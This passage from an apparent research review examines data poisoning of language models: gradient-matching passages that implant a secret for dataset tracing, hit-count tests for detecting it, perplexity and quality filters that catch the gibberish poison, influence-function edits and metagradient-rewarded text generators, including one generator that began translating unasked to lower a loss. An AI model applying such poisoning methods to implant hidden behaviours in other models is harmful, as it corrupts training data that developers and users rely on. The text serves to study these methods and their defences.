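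A blend of tokens can match a gradient that no single token matches. Suppose a token with embedding $e$ produces the poison gradient $(1,\,e)$, the secret gradient is $(1,\,0)$, and the vocabulary has two tokens, at $e=1$ and $e=-1$. An equal blend has embedding 0, so its gradient has a cosine of 1 with the secret gradient, while either real token's gradient has a cosine of only 0.71. Two passages, one with each token, produce gradients that sum to $(2,\,0)$, which is also perfectly aligned. A large model is not this simple, but averaging over many passages may recover some of the alignment lost by replacing blends with real tokens.

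The first-order approximation is much harder to justify here than in *DPOison-VL*. The trained models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each started from new random weights and took about 9,500 updates, on 5 billion tokens for the smaller models and 10 billion for the largest. Poison made up 0.003% of the tokens in the main experiments, or 150,000 out of 5 billion.

### Testing for the secret

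The owner needs only the model's most likely next tokens, which some companies reveal, and not their exact probabilities. If the model never saw the owner's data, a randomly chosen secret token has a chance of $20/49{,}136$, or about 1 in 2,457, of being among its top 20 predictions. With $n$ secret tokens and a list of the top $\ell$ out of $V$, the chance of at least $k$ hits is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-j}$$

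With four secrets of five tokens each, even four hits out of 20 would have a probability of about $10^{-10}$, and 17 hits about $3\times10^{-55}$. For the largest model, Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value of $1.09\times10^{-55}$. The test requires no assumptions about the model, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of secret. But to convince anyone else, the owner would have to prove that they chose the secret before querying the model.

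Bouaziz and colleagues report that poison transfers better from larger models, based on p-values of $8.13\times10^{-4}$, $2.48\times10^{-7}$ and $3.37\times10^{-11}$ against a 135-million-parameter victim for poison made on the small, medium and large models. These p-values correspond to one, two and three hits out of four, so each large drop reflects only one more hit. They are good evidence that the victim saw the data, but weak evidence about which surrogate is best.

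With five-token responses, the share of secret tokens in the top 20 was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that bigger models are more sensitive. But the largest model also trained on twice as much data with the same share of poison, so its training data contained twice as many poisoned tokens.

That may matter, because another of their tests suggests that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the data. With 150,000 poisoned tokens among 5, 10 or 20 billion tokens, the 360-million-parameter model got 25%, 25% and 20% of the response right. The paper puts the critical amount at about 120,000 poisoned tokens, but its figures give 150,000. The test used only one secret, but the result fits a finding that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites from earlier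 work, that poisoning takes surprisingly few documents whatever the size of the dataset.

The models also retained the secrets after fine-tuning on a billion clean tokens, with accuracies still at 20%, 80% and 100%. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the five-pass test of altered images, because the poison was no longer in the data. But the fine-tuning text came from the same sources as the pretraining text, and text that differed more might have erased more.

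A victim with a different vocabulary is harder to test. When the trainer used Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits text differently, a 360-million-parameter model still ranked 59% of the secret tokens among its top 20 predictions. But the secret's tokens are no longer uniformly random after conversion to the new vocabulary, so the guarantee on false alarms no longer applies.

### Filtering out the poisoned text

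The poisoned passages are ungrammatical gibberish made of names and fragments that lie near the secret in gradient space. An ordinary text-quality classifier labeled all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also say a trainer could catch them with a perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model finds improbable. They don't report how much ordinary text either filter would discard.

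Dataset tracing in this form therefore works only if the trainer doesn't filter the text again after obtaining it. The experiments placed the poison directly in a prepared training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* follows planted text through crawling, extraction and filtering, and stresses that curation may remove it before training. Dataset owners also have to add their poison before publication, so the method can't protect datasets that are already public.

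Gradient matching doesn't have to produce unreadable text, since Nguyen and colleagues include readability in their objective. It is not yet known whether readable passages could implant a secret during pretraining. Wallace and colleagues found that about half of their poisoned examples were easy to detect by perplexity or by their closeness to misclassified test sentences, but finding 90% required inspecting a large part of the training set.

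Editing existing training data has worked less well for language than for images. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to compute small changes to training documents. These functions account for curvature with an approximate inverse Hessian, as in implicit differentiation. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the method changes behavior reliably only in vision, and its effects on language models fade with longer training. Accounting for curvature evidently didn't solve the problems of discrete text and drift.

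### Rewarding a text generator

An attacker, or anyone else who designs training data, can differentiate with respect to a text's weight in the training loss, which is a number, instead of its words. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write training texts for another. The metagradient with respect to each text's weight measures how much that text helps reach the chosen target, and they use it as the generator's reward.

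If the trained model takes one step of plain gradient descent, this reward reduces to the inner product of the text's gradient and the target gradient. Thrush and colleagues found that rewards computed with plain gradient descent failed, while those computed with Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, worked even with one step. The generator learned, for example, to paraphrase English articles in German because this lowered the trained model's loss on German text, although nobody had asked it to translate.

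Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the target gradient is $(1,\,1)$, recent gradients have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1 for the two parameters, and a text has gradient $(-1,\,0.5)$. The plain inner product is $-0.5$, so the text appears to work against the target. After rescaling, the inner product is $-0.1+5=4.9$.

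Computing the rewards over more training steps also helped, but less clearly. In one test, the texts had to imprint a 42-pixel picture of the number 67 in the weights of GPT-2, a small language model, over 96 training steps. Thrush and colleagues computed the rewards over 1, 8 or 96 steps. Only the rewards computed with Adam over 96 steps produced a perfect picture, and that took a second attempt. Across the tests, they saw only a weak relationship between the number of steps and the result, though longer calculations were generally more stable.

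Jian and Yang's altered images worked against victims trained with AdamW even though the attack aligned plain gradients, so an attack can sometimes succeed while ignoring the optimizer. Their goal was less demanding than setting individual weights, and they had hundreds of images to adjust pixel by pixel. They did not test whether aligning the rescaled gradients would make the attack stronger.
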